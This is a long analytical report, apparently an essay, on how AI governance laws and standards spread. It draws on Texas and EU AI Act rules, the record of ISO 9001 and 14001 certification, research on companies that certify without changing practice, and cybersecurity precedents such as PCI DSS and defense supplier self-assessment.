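Penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that the company could have corrected, from $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not, and up to $40,000 a day for one that continues. But before seeking a penalty, the attorney general must give the company 60 days to fix the problem.

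The Texas attorney general's power to investigate may matter more than the defence. After a single complaint through the state's website, the attorney general can demand a description of the system's purpose, data, performance measures, known limits and monitoring. Ferraro and Saber (2025), in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, expect this to expose many private companies to regulatory review. A company that has worked through the Map and Measure functions of NIST's framework would already have most of this information on file, while others would have to reconstruct it under a deadline. This advantage is modest, and only a company that expects a complaint would do the work in advance to get it.

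### What the EU requires of deployers

The EU AI Act puts the heavier duties on providers, its term for developers. The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, document and test it, run a quality management system, and show that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. High-risk uses include hiring, education and credit assessment.

Deployers of high-risk systems have fewer duties than providers. They must use the system according to the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and make sure any input data they control are relevant. They must also monitor the system, stop using it and alert the provider if it appears dangerous, and keep the automatic logs for at least six months. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, and deployers must tell people when such a system helps make decisions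 about them. Public bodies, and companies that use AI to judge individuals' creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use.

Most of these are level 4 duties. The duty to stop using a dangerous system resembles NIST's provision on switching systems off, but a deployer who ignores the duty can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

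A deployer can also become a provider without meaning to. If the lender used a general-purpose chatbot to score borrowers, it would turn the chatbot into a high-risk system and take on the provider's duties as well.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026 for most stand-alone systems, but Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on July 27, according to Cooley. The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems used in employment, education and credit, as the National Law Review reports. For AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, they start on August 2, 2028, according to the Portuguese law firm VdA. One reason for the delay, according to the law firm Cobalt, is that the technical standards, the systems for assessing products and the Commission's guidelines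 were not ready.

### Why a certificate is not enough in Europe

ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonized European standard, so following it brings no presumption of compliance with the Act. A harmonized standard would not help a deployer either, because the presumption covers the requirements for high-risk systems and general-purpose models, which bind the companies that build them. A lender that uses an AI product therefore gets no presumption for its own duties, either from a standard or from the product's provider.

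To certify a company, an ISO auditor examines its general process for managing risk, whereas an EU inspector would want to know whether a competent person oversaw this credit system, whether the company kept the system's logs for six months, and whether refused applicants knew about the AI. A lender whose certificate covers its loans would probably find those records faster than an uncertified one, but it could still have failed to make them.

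### When a penalty makes a program worthwhile

A company that thought only about money would adopt a risk program if the penalties it expected to avoid, plus any other gains, came to more than the program's cost:

*p* × *n* × *F* + *G* > *C*

Here *p* is the yearly chance that the attorney general brings and wins a case, *n* the number of violations, *F* the penalty for each, *G* the other gains and *C* the yearly cost.

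Suppose Colorado's 2024 act had gone into force and a company refused 200 applicants a year with help from AI. The act's maximum penalty is $20,000 per violation, and the other figures in this example are hypothetical. If each refusal without a program counted as one violation, the maximum penalty for a year's refusals would be $4 million. Assume that a program would prevent all these violations, cost $150,000 a year and bring $30,000 a year in other gains, such as fewer mistakes.

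| Situation (invented values) | Expected penalty avoided | Plus other gains | Adopt at a cost of $150,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law in force, 5% chance of a penalty | $200,000 | $230,000 | Yes |
| Law in force, 2% chance | $80,000 | $110,000 | No |
| 5% chance, but only an even chance that the law takes effect that year | $100,000 | $130,000 | No |
| Law postponed for the year | $0 | $30,000 | No |

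The company breaks even at a 3% chance of a penalty. For Colorado, 5% seems like an overestimate because the enforcement budget is so small. New York City's inspectors checked only 32 companies in two years.

Uncertainty matters most when a company decides whether to prepare early. Suppose a program takes six months to build. Starting six months before the law's date costs an extra $75,000. Waiting until the date leaves the company exposed for six months, at an expected cost of $100,000 if the law does take effect. The company should start early only if it thinks the law has more than a 75% chance of taking effect. A Colorado company that had already seen the date move once could reasonably have put the chance lower. It would have been right to wait, because the program lost its legal purpose in May 2026.

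The 2026 act changes the answer more than any delay does. A company can now avoid the penalties by sending notices, explaining refusals and reviewing them, which might cost $40,000 a year. Spending the other $110,000 on the full program would bring only the $30,000 in other gains. Raising the chance of a penalty to 50% would encourage better notices but not a full program, because the state no longer penalizes companies for lacking one. The 60-day correction period weakens even that incentive, though the attorney general need not offer it for knowing violations, so a company that deliberately waits to be caught risks losing it.

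Real companies also have motives that this calculation leaves out. Many follow a law because it is the law, and a board may fear a discrimination suit or a news story more than a fine. These motives would increase *G*, as would a large customer that insists on a program. The calculation is more reliable about the effect of company size. A program for 2,000 refused applicants costs less than ten times as much as one for 200, while the possible penalties are ten times as high. Large companies should therefore adopt programs first, and the surveys suggest that they do.

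### Whether companies kept preparing

Most evidence of what companies did as the dates moved is indirect. Colorado's first postponement is some evidence that many were not ready, since complaints about readiness came about five months before the original date, though lobbying groups have an obvious reason to exaggerate such problems.

The same complaint returned in October 2026, when technology, banking and other business groups told the attorney general that the time allowed was too short, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least twelve months after the final rules on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby. The attorney general had offered only a statement that enforcement would focus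 on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw objected that this would not bind anyone and gave businesses no basis for planning. The objection is fair, but the statute's main duties have been public since May, and a company could write a notice and train a reviewer without waiting for the rules.

McKinsey's survey, however, found more policies and higher maturity scores than a year before, even though it ran after Colorado's first postponement and shortly after the European Commission had proposed its own. Companies evidently did not abandon the subject when the dates began to slip. But many also called regulatory uncertainty an obstacle, and the survey doesn't show whether the same companies postponed expensive work, such as testing, while continuing to write policies. The calculation suggests they would, because a policy costs little to write early and remains useful if the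 law changes.

### The cybersecurity safe harbours

Several states had already tried rewarding companies for following cybersecurity frameworks. Ohio was first, in 2018. Its law gives a company that suffers a data breach a defence against claims that poor security caused it, if the company had a written security program that reasonably conformed to a recognized framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework or the ISO/IEC 27000 family. Utah passed a similar law in 2021. Connecticut's law, passed the same year, protects companies only from punitive damages, and not if they were grossly negligent.

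These safe harbours are better designed than Colorado's 2024 defence in that they protect companies from private lawsuits, which can follow a breach within days and cost far more than a state penalty. Colorado's defence would have applied only to cases brought by the attorney general, who might never have brought one.

They also require more than a document. An Ohio company has to maintain its program and comply with it, and has to prove this after a breach, when the other side's lawyers will look for controls that the company never carried out. A policy copied from NIST's headings would probably fail. This strictness is good for anyone who wants level 4, but it makes the reward less valuable in advance, because a company can't be sure that its program will pass until it is in court. The law requires no certificate, so the company can't settle the question earlier by hiring an auditor.

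Several legislatures have passed such laws, but this is little evidence that they work, since a safe harbour costs the state almost nothing and sounds reasonable to both businesses and consumer groups. A fair test would compare security spending and breaches at Ohio companies with those at similar companies in neighboring states, before and after 2018. That would be difficult because a company that sells nationwide can be sued in states with no such defence, so the Ohio law changes only part of its risk. Insurers and large customers were also pressing companies in every state to adopt many of the same controls in those years.

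## ISO 9001 and ISO 14001: how earlier management standards spread

At the end of 2025, companies held about 2.35 million certificates to ISO 9001 and ISO 14001, although few countries have a general law requiring certification and few companies get a legal defence from it. ISO 9001 covers quality management, which is how a company makes sure its products and services meet its customers' requirements. ISO 14001 covers environmental management, such as handling waste and emissions. Both are management system standards, and companies certify to them in much the same way as to ISO/IEC 42001.

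The history of ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 is useful because researchers have had thirty years to study why companies certified and what changed afterwards. Certificate counts measure level 5, an outside check, but research on symbolic adoption shows that some certified companies had never really reached level 4.

### Growth since 1993

ISO published the first quality standards, the ISO 9000 family, in 1987. It began surveying certificates in January 1993, when there were 27,816. The United Kingdom held 18,577 of these, or two-thirds, because it had already had a national quality standard for several years, according to ISO's survey for 2000. ISO 14001 followed in September 1996.

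The early figures in the table come from ISO's survey for 2002, and the latest from Global ACI. The ISO 9001 figures until 2002 include the related standards ISO 9002 and ISO 9003, since ISO counted them together.

| End of year | ISO 9001 certificates | ISO 14001 certificates |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 127,349 | 257 (to drafts) |
| 1996 | 162,701 | 1,491 |
| 1997 | 223,299 | 4,433 |
| 1998 | 271,847 | 7,887 |
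| 2000 | 408,631 | 22,897 |
| 2002 | 561,747 | 49,462 |
| 2016 | 1,106,356 | 346,147 |
| 2018 | 878,664 | 307,059 |
| 2022 | 1,265,216 | 528,903 |
| 2023 | 837,978 | 300,410 |
| 2024 | 1,474,118 | 676,232 |
| 2025 | 1,611,729 | 739,390 |

Taken at face value, the table shows two collapses, one before 2018 and one in 2023. Both are mostly artifacts of counting.

### Why the count dropped and recovered

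In 2023 the total number of ISO 9001 certificates fell by a third and the number of ISO 14001 certificates by 43%. Umweltbundesamt's *Weltweite Anzahl an ISO 14001 Zertifikaten* (2025), a chart from Germany's environment agency, explains that China's accreditation body did not take part in that year's survey. Kline, in *ISO 9001 Certification Number*, an article for risk managers, says nobody knows why.

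The totals jumped in 2024, when the survey included China again. According to GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a certifier's infographic, China held 651,851 ISO 9001 certificates, 44% of the world total, and 56% of all ISO 14001 certificates. Without China, the 2024 totals would be about 822,000 and 295,000, each roughly 2% below the 2023 figures. This comparison is rough, because the 2023 figures may include some Chinese certificates from foreign certifiers, but it suggests that the number of certificates outside China barely changed. The one-year increases in the infographic, 76% for ISO 9001 and 125% for ISO 14001, are therefore almost no guide to how many companies started to certify.

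The earlier drop came from a change in how certificates were counted. Certifiers used to report some certificates once for every site they covered, so a company with one certificate and ten factories could count as ten. *The value of ISO certification*, published by CQI, the British professional body for quality managers, reports that ISO gave this change as one reason the ISO 9001 total fell by 4% in 2017. The total fell by about another 17% in 2018, and Umweltbundesamt warns that figures from 2018 onward are not comparable with earlier ones.

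The survey has always had weaknesses like these. Until at least 2000, ISO counted accredited and unaccredited certificates together. In 2000 it also subtracted 1,900 British certificates to correct a certifier's mistake from 1999. Not all certifiers take part every year. According to the consultancy Mesopartner, the 2019 survey was missing some certifiers in Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and other countries.

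Certifications may dip again, because companies have to move to the new edition of a standard to stay certified. ISO published a new edition of ISO 14001 in April 2026, and Wright (2026), in *ISO launches update to 9001 quality management standard*, reports that a new ISO 9001 followed in September. When an earlier edition of ISO 9001 expired in 2003, ISO found that some certificate holders had missed the deadline to switch.

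The number of certificates has fallen in some countries even though the world total has grown. The United States had 38,927 ISO 9000 certificates at the end of 2002 and 28,783 ISO 9001 certificates in 2024. Some of that fall is due to the change in counting. Kline thinks companies moving their manufacturing abroad may explain some of the recent losses, which would fit a standard that spread mainly among manufacturers.

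### Comparing a young standard at the same age

ISO 14001 is the better comparison for ISO/IEC 42001, because ISO counted its certificates from the start. It had 4,433 after 15 months, 7,887 after 27 months and 22,897 after 51 months. Interpolating between the first two figures gives about 7,000 at two years, the age ISO/IEC 42001 reached in December 2025. If ISMS.online is right that fewer than 500 organizations had certified to ISO/IEC 42001 by early 2026, it has spread at less than a tenth of the pace of ISO 14001.

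The old numbers somewhat overstate how quickly ISO 14001 spread, because they include unaccredited certificates, which the current survey leaves out, and because some companies had certified to drafts before the standard was published. But this is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap. If the true count for ISO/IEC 42001 is in the thousands, as it may be, the two standards have had fairly similar starts.

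ISO/IEC 42001 cannot yet be compared with ISO 9000 at the same age. The first survey of ISO 9000 came nearly six years after that standard was published, and ISO/IEC 42001 will not be that old until late 2029.

Early certificate counts are a poor guide to how widely a standard will spread. ISO 14001 had 22,897 certificates at the end of 2000 and more than thirty times as many in 2025. That growth depended on who started asking for certification.

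### Governments, multinationals and trade partners

*Global Competition, Institutions, and the Diffusion of Organizational Practices* (Guler, Guillén and Macpherson, 2002) tests several explanations for the spread of ISO 9000, using the number of certificates in 85 countries from 1993 to 1998. Certificates were more common where the state and foreign multinationals had more weight in the economy. Both are large buyers, and suppliers that depend on them usually accept their conditions.

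Certification spread between countries that traded heavily with each other, partly because foreign buyers asked for it and partly because business partners came to share ideas of good practice. It also spread between countries that competed for the same customers. If Turkish and Portuguese textile mills sell to the same German retailers, for example, a Turkish mill has reason to get certified when the Portuguese mills do, even if no retailer has asked for it yet.

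The study compares countries, so it can't show why any particular company certified. Countries where governments buy a lot also differ from others in many ways, and a regression can adjust only for the differences that researchers measured.

*Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains* (Corbett, 2006) used survey data on thousands of firms in nine countries to test whether the standard spread from customers to their suppliers. Under this hypothesis, European companies certified first, and their foreign suppliers followed in order to keep selling to them. Those suppliers then asked their own suppliers at home to certify, so the standard reached companies that exported nothing. The data broadly supported this account.

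*A Spatiotemporal Analysis of the Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 and ISO 14000 Certification* (Albuquerque, Bronnenberg and Corbett, 2007) compared how the two standards spread across 56 countries. ISO 9000 spread mainly between neighbors and trading partners. ISO 14000 also spread between neighbors, but cultural similarity mattered more than trade. This makes sense because a supplier's defective parts harm the buyer directly, while its pollution does not. A buyer who asks for an environmental certificate is more likely to be responding to public concern in its own country, and people in similar countries care about similar things.

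The AI standard falls between ISO 9001 and ISO 14001. A lender is harmed directly if its supplier's drafting assistant invents an applicant's income, so it has reason, as the buyer, to ask the supplier for a certificate. An applicant who is wrongly refused is more like people living downstream of a polluting factory, because the lender may lose very little from the refusal.

### The carmakers' demand

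The clearest case of customers pushing suppliers to adopt ISO 14001 comes from the American car industry. In September 1999 Ford and General Motors told their suppliers to certify. Ford wanted each supplier to certify at least one factory by the end of 2001, and every factory that shipped to Ford by July 2003. General Motors set a deadline of the end of 2002.

ISO's country figures give only weak support to the idea that this worked. From the end of 1999 to the end of 2002, the number of ISO 14001 certificates rose from 636 to 2,620 in the United States and from 63 to 369 in Mexico, where many car parts are made. The American number roughly quadrupled, but that was only a little faster than the world total, which grew to three and a half times its 1999 level. The figures cover all industries and don't distinguish suppliers that certified for Ford from companies that would have done so anyway.

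Delmas and Montiel (2009) found in *Greening the Supply Chain* that when carmakers asked American suppliers to certify, those with more specialized assets were more likely to do so. A supplier whose presses can make only one carmaker's doors has no other buyer, while a supplier of ordinary bolts can sell elsewhere and wait to see whether the carmaker enforces its request.

Supply chains spread certification much more in some industries than in others. Of the about 317,000 ISO 9000 certificates that ISO could assign to an industry in 2000, makers of metal products held 40,713 and makers of electrical and optical equipment held 38,148. Health and social work had 3,820, and finance, real estate and rental together had 4,367. Hospitals and lenders, which are among the main deployers of AI, held few certificates even after the standard had become routine in manufacturing. If ISO/IEC 42001 spreads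 the same way, it could remain rare among them for decades.

### Responsible Care: promises without audits

Certificate counts don't measure whether certified companies do anything differently. One way to find out is to look at a program without certificates, then at the programs that had them.

The American chemical industry adopted Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of the industry's main trade association had to commit to codes of practice on matters such as pollution and safety. No outsider checked whether they complied, and the association did not punish those that didn't.

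*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with other chemical companies. It used the emissions of listed chemicals that more than 3,000 American plants reported to the government's Toxics Release Inventory from 1987 to 1996. Emissions fell across the industry, but members improved no faster than non-members, and by some estimates more slowly.

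A later study, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), found worse results. It compared members' plants with statistically similar non-member plants between 1988 and 2001, weighting each chemical by its toxicity. Members' plants polluted 15.9% more than they would have outside the program, while the average plant in the sample was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year.

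The safety program may have raised pollution because membership earned companies some goodwill and so relieved the pressure to spend money on cleaner equipment, or the comparison may have missed some difference between the companies. *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (Lenox and Nash, 2003) found that programs without explicit sanctions tended to attract the more polluting firms in an industry, which have the most to gain from a good name. Neither study gives reason to think that the promises alone reduced pollution. The association later required members to have outsiders certify their management systems.

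Like the NIST framework, Responsible Care had no inspector, but members had to sign up to its codes as a condition of membership. That is a bigger commitment than a company makes by saying the NIST framework influences it.

### Certified plants and pollution

The evidence on ISO 14001, which does require an outside audit, is more favorable. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied about 3,700 American facilities subject to air pollution rules and found that joining ISO 14001 improved their compliance with the law. Their companion paper, *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), covered more than 3,000 facilities and found that certified ones reduced their emissions more than the others did.

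They explain this by comparing the standard to a club. Membership gives a company a good reputation that it couldn't get by making the same improvements on its own, so a plant will do some things for the certificate that it would not otherwise pay for. They call the standard a "weak sword" because the penalties for slacking are mild. An auditor can withdraw the certificate, but the public rarely hears about it.

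ISO's figures show that companies seldom lost certificates by failing an audit. By the end of 2000, certifiers had reported withdrawing 15,886 ISO 9000 certificates, 2,168 of them because the company failed a renewal audit. For ISO 14001, failed renewal audits accounted for 10 of 262 withdrawals, at a time when there were 22,897 certificates. The reason was unknown or "other" for about two-thirds of the ISO 9000 withdrawals, so more companies may have failed, but even if all of them had, the number would be small beside the 408,631 certificates still valid. Companies may have fixed their problems before the auditor returned, which is the purpose of the audit, or the auditors may have been easy to satisfy.

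### Certified companies and their workers

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) is the most careful large study of ISO 9001. It examines how certification affected employees, because critics had feared that making companies write down their procedures would make jobs more repetitive and perhaps more dangerous.

A study of nearly 1,000 companies in California matched certified companies with similar uncertified ones and followed both groups over time. The certified companies were far less likely to go out of business. Among the survivors, sales and employment grew by roughly a tenth more than at the matched companies, and total payroll and average earnings also rose faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

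Higher sales after certification do not show that quality improved, because the certificate itself may have attracted customers. Terlaak and King (2006), in *The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard*, tried to separate these explanations at American factories. Certified factories grew faster after they certified, but operational improvements did not account for the growth, and it was larger where buyers had more trouble finding out about their suppliers. So the certificate seems to have worked at least partly as a signal. A signal can increase a supplier's sales, and perhaps help buyers if the better factories are the ones that certify, without making the factory better.

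### How far matching removes selection effects

Better companies may be more likely to certify in the first place, and there is good evidence of this selection effect. Heras, Dick and Casadesús (2002), in *ISO 9000 Registration's Impact on Sales and Profitability*, followed 800 Spanish companies, half of which certified. The certified companies were more profitable, but they already had been before certifying, and there was no sign that certification increased their profitability. In a survey taken only afterwards, the whole difference would have looked like an effect of the standard.

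Toffel (2006), in *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, studied thousands of American manufacturing plants and found that those certified to ISO 14001 already had better environmental records than the rest before they certified. They also improved more afterwards than plants that had looked equally likely to certify but did not.

Such comparisons usually use a propensity score, which estimates how likely a company was to certify given its size, industry, past growth and other recorded traits. Researchers pair each certified company with an uncertified one that had a similar score and compare how much each changed after certification. Matching adjusts for differences in the recorded traits, and comparing changes instead of levels also removes any fixed difference between the two companies.

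Matching companies can't remove a difference that nobody recorded. Two machine shops might match on sales, staff and growth, but one owner plans to expand and the other plans to retire in two years. The first hires a quality manager, who gets the shop certified, while the second sees no point in certification. If the first shop has grown three years later and the second has closed, a researcher comparing them would attribute both outcomes to certification. Levine and Toffel's finding on survival is particularly vulnerable to this problem, because a company that expects to close soon is unlikely to pay for an audit. Their findings on growth among survivors are probably less vulnerable, but could still be biased.

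Results can also depend on the choice of comparison companies. *The Financial Impact of ISO 9000 Certification in the United States* (Corbett, Montes-Sancho and Kirsch, 2005) found that publicly traded manufacturers did better financially than a control group after their first certificate, but the timing and size of the gain varied with the method used to choose the control group.

Potoski and Prakash modeled plants' decision to join ISO 14001 together with its effect on their pollution, to separate that effect from differences between the plants that joined and those that didn't. This method can account for unrecorded differences, but only if some factor leads plants to join and affects their pollution in no other way. Such a factor is hard to find, and no one can prove that it meets this condition.

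The effects of certification are probably real but smaller than they appear in raw comparisons. Certified companies were often better before they were certified, and some then improved a bit more. No one has assigned certification at random, which would settle the matter, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

By the standards of this research, McKinsey's comparison of organizations with and without clear owners for responsible AI is a raw one.

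### Certificates without the practice

*Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (Boiral, 2007) studied nine certified industrial organizations in Canada and found that daily work often didn't match the documents. Managers valued the certificate for the company's image and external relations. Employees knew little about the system, and many saw it as paperwork that tended to get attention when an audit was near.

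Boiral's *ISO Certificates as Organizational Degrees?* (2012) later compared the certificate to a university degree. Some companies prepare for an audit the way some students cram for an exam, learning what the examiner wants and forgetting it afterwards. AstraZeneca's business areas also set up procedures because an audit was coming, although some of that work may well have lasted.

A study of nine organizations can't show how common this was, and a researcher who calls a standard a "rational myth" in a subtitle was probably skeptical of it. But larger surveys found similar results. In *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, Aravind and Christmann (2011) asked certified American facilities how thoroughly they had implemented ISO 14001 and compared the answers with environmental performance. Facilities that had implemented it well performed better than those that had implemented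 it poorly, and the poor implementers did no better than facilities without a certificate.

This would explain why studies of ISO 14001 disagree. A study will find an effect if its sample includes many serious implementers, but not if it includes many crammers. Because all of these facilities were certified, the certificate alone was a weak guide to which group a facility belonged to. In terms of the five levels, they had all reached level 5 on paper, but some had skipped level 4.

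The facilities reported on their own implementation, which is a weakness because managers at plants with falling emissions may have rated their efforts more generously. The direction of the result is still believable, since it is hard to see how written procedures that nobody uses could reduce emissions.

### When companies used the system

In *Firm Self-Regulation through International Certifiable Standards*, Christmann and Taylor (2006) surveyed companies in China certified to ISO 9000, many of which supplied foreign customers, to learn why some companies take certification seriously. All had passed an audit, but they differed in how closely they followed the standard in their everyday work.

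How fully companies implemented the standard depended largely on their customers. They did more when customers cared about quality, monitored them closely, and could be expected to punish poor compliance, for example by taking their orders elsewhere. Christmann and Taylor concluded that companies choose their level of compliance strategically. A supplier whose customers check only that it has a certificate has little reason to do more than certification requires.

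This weakens the argument that a certificate saves the buyer from having to check, because the certificate seems to have worked best where customers kept checking anyway. The lender could apply this with little effort by asking its software supplier for the last three error reports on the drafting assistant, and what the supplier changed after each, instead of just filing the certificate.

Monitoring by a regulator has a similar effect. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, followed American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities that had committed to regulate themselves were more likely to follow through if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and if they had made the commitment without being explicitly threatened. Those with a poor record were much less likely to follow through.

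The second condition makes it harder to use laws to influence companies. A company that makes a promise because it has just been threatened may think the promise is all it has to do to be left alone. Frequent inspection of every company doesn't have that drawback. American banks under the 2011 guidance were inspected in roughly this way, and New York employers were not.

Auditors' incentives matter too. In the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires many factories to have their pollution audited, factories chose and paid their auditors, as companies do with ISO certifiers. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a two-year experiment there. They assigned auditors at random to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent others to repeat some of the measurements.

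Under the ordinary system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Under the new one they reported much more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution. These audits covered emissions, not management systems, and accreditation may keep ISO certifiers more honest than Gujarat's auditors were. But this is the only randomized study in this group, and it suggests that who chooses and pays the auditor matters a good deal. Kline raises a related concern that ISO 9001 auditors whose pay has not risen for years may be cutting corners.

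### What the reviews conclude

Reviewers of the literature are moderately positive about ISO 14001 and quite critical of the research. *Adoption and Outcomes of ISO 14001* (Boiral, Guillaumie and colleagues, 2018) found that most studies reported benefits, but that many relied on what managers at certified companies said about their own performance. *ISO 14001, EMAS and Environmental Performance* (Erauskin-Tolosa and colleagues, 2020) pooled dozens of studies of ISO 14001 and its European Union counterpart, EMAS, and found that certified organizations had better environmental performance on average. Pooling makes the average more precise, but if most of the studies failed to account for selection, the pooled result has the same bias.

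EVS's *ISO 14001 and greenhouse gas emissions* (2026) reports preliminary research by Canada's standards body, which found that a 1% increase in a country's ISO 14001 certificates goes with 0.14% lower greenhouse gas emissions per unit of GDP. This is weak evidence that certificates cut emissions, because countries that are modernizing their industry tend to acquire cleaner factories and more certificates at the same time. The research also covers more than two decades, so it would have had to correct for the survey's change of method in 2018. It also comes from a standards body, and standards bodies earn money from standards.

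The plant-level studies are better evidence. Certifying to ISO 14001 and following it probably reduces a company's pollution somewhat, and ISO 9001 probably helps companies grow, partly by reassuring buyers. When a company certifies and then goes back to working as before, there is little evidence of any effect beyond higher sales.

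## Cybersecurity: from voluntary framework to contract condition

NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework in February 2014, almost nine years before its AI framework. It wrote both for the same kinds of companies, such as hospitals, banks and manufacturers that mostly use technology they did not build. The two documents also have a similar structure. The cybersecurity framework began with five functions (Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover), and NIST added a sixth, Govern, in 2024. No law requires private companies in general to use the cybersecurity framework.

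The cybersecurity framework is therefore the closest precedent for the AI one. It spread widely as a set of common terms, but companies that proved their controls worked usually did so because a card network, the military, a customer or an insurer demanded it. Those making the demands mostly used other, more specific lists of controls.

### A framework that nobody could count

The NIST Cybersecurity Framework originated in an early 2013 executive order on critical infrastructure, according to Insurance Journal's *Most Critical Infrastructure Sectors Haven’t Adopted NIST Cybersecurity Framework* (2022). Critical infrastructure consists of the 16 sectors the country most depends on, such as energy and health care.

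The first adoption figures came from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. The research firm Gartner estimated that 30% of US organizations used the framework in 2015 and predicted 50% by 2020. In 2016 Tenable, which sells software for finding security weaknesses, paid for a survey of 338 IT and security professionals. Of these, 29% said their organizations used the NIST framework, compared with 47% for the payment card industry's standard and 35% for ISO's security standards.

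"Used" could mean anything from level 2 (influence) to level 4 (working controls). The 29% is close to the 33% of organizations that named NIST's AI framework as an influence in McKinsey's survey, three years after the framework's release. The questions and samples differ too much for a firm comparison, but the AI framework doesn't seem to be spreading much more slowly than the cybersecurity framework did.

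In May 2017 an executive order required federal agencies to use the framework and to report on their cybersecurity risks within 90 days. The reports let OMB assess security programs across agencies, which nobody could do across companies. In 2018 OMB rated the programs of 71 out of 96 agencies as "at risk" or "high risk".

Congress asked GAO to find out how widely private companies had adopted the framework. GAO's February 2018 review, *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, recommended that the agencies in charge of each sector develop ways to measure adoption. According to FedScoop's *Agencies need to better track adoption of cyber framework in critical infrastructure*, neither those agencies nor the industry councils they worked with had kept records of adoption, because it was voluntary.

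Two years later, GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020) found that two of the nine lead agencies had a method for determining adoption and two others had started on one. The other five had none, although 13 of the 16 sectors had taken steps to encourage companies to use the framework, as HSToday reported. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022) found that the lead agencies had determined the extent of adoption in only three sectors, eight years after the framework was published.

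Federal Times' *Agencies fail to adequately measure critical infrastructure adoption of NIST cyber framework* (2018) lists four reasons officials gave GAO for why companies did not adopt the framework: limited resources, a lack of knowledge and skills, conflicting requirements from regulators or industry, and other priorities. Lack of knowledge and limited resources are also the top obstacles to responsible AI in McKinsey's survey. Of the four reasons, only "other priorities" is missing from McKinsey's published answers.

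### Card payments: a duty that merchants keep losing hold of

Unlike NIST, the major card companies impose the security standard they wrote by contract, through the banks that process merchants' payments. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) has 12 requirements, which cover matters such as encrypting card numbers, restricting access and testing networks. A bank can pass on fines to a merchant that breaks the rules, or stop processing its card payments. The largest merchants need a yearly assessment by a qualified assessor, while most smaller ones assess themselves with a questionnaire.

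The PCI Security Standards Council, which the card companies set up to maintain the standard, does not enforce it. In *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report* (2018), the council's technology chief says it has no insight into compliance surveys either. The best public figures come from Verizon, a telecommunications company that also sells security assessments. They measure the share of organizations that met every requirement at an interim check, before the company has fixed any faults. The table combines Verizon (2022) with accounts of earlier editions in eWeek's *PCI DSS Compliance Is Low but Shows Improvement* (2014), Digital Transactions, Security Management's *Payment Problems*, and the council's interview.

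| Year of assessment (selected) | Met every requirement at the interim check |
|---|---|
| 2012 | 7.5% |
| 2013 | 11.1% |
| 2014 | 20% |
| 2016 | 55.4% |
| 2017 | 52.5% |
| 2019 | 27.9% |
| 2020 | 43.4% |

This is unusually good evidence about level 4 because an outsider examined the controls. It is also discouraging, because even in the best year nearly half of these organizations had let at least one control lapse, although they were under contract and knew an assessor was coming.

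Meeting every requirement is a severe test, however. A company with a 90% chance of meeting each of the 12 requirements would have only a 28% chance of meeting them all if the chances were independent (0.9^12 ≈ 0.28). In practice lapses probably cluster, but a company that fails the check may still have most of its controls running. The organizations assessed also changed from year to year, which could partly explain a swing of 10 points.

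More recently, Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report Key Insights* (2024) similarly reports that only about half of organizations could sustain regular testing of their networks and applications, and about half could sustain secure development and upkeep of their systems. Still, the card industry has done much better than AI governance. In the survey by Reuel and colleagues, hardly any large companies had nearly all their relevant AI controls in full operation, even by their own assessment.

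A passed assessment can quickly lose its value. In September 2013, assessors certified that Target, the American retailer, met the card standard. Within about three months, thieves had stolen some 40 million card numbers from its systems. Verizon, quoted in Digital Transactions, says an assessment proves only that a company could show compliance "at that moment", for the sample of sites and devices the assessor looked at.

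### Defense suppliers who graded themselves

The US Defense Department at first relied on a contract clause, without inspections. Suppliers that handled sensitive but unclassified information, such as drawings of parts, had until December 31, 2017 to implement a different NIST document, Special Publication 800-171. It contains 110 security requirements, which are far more specific than anything in the Cybersecurity Framework. Suppliers accepted this duty by signing the contract, and the department let them meet it with a security plan and a list of the gaps they intended to close. A company could therefore satisfy the clause with something close to level 3.

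In July 2019 the department's inspector general reported on visits to a small group of suppliers. It found that some suppliers lacked basic controls such as strong passwords and multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and that contracting offices had no process for verifying a supplier's security before awarding a contract. The sample was too small to estimate how many suppliers fell short overall.

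From late 2020, many suppliers had to score their own cybersecurity on a scale from −203 to 110 and file the result in a government database. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, filed a score of 104 in January 2021. According to the Justice Department, a consultant told the company in July 2022 that its true score was −142, and it did not correct the record until June 2023, after receiving a subpoena. It paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the case. Most suppliers presumably scored themselves more honestly, but nobody routinely checked the scores.

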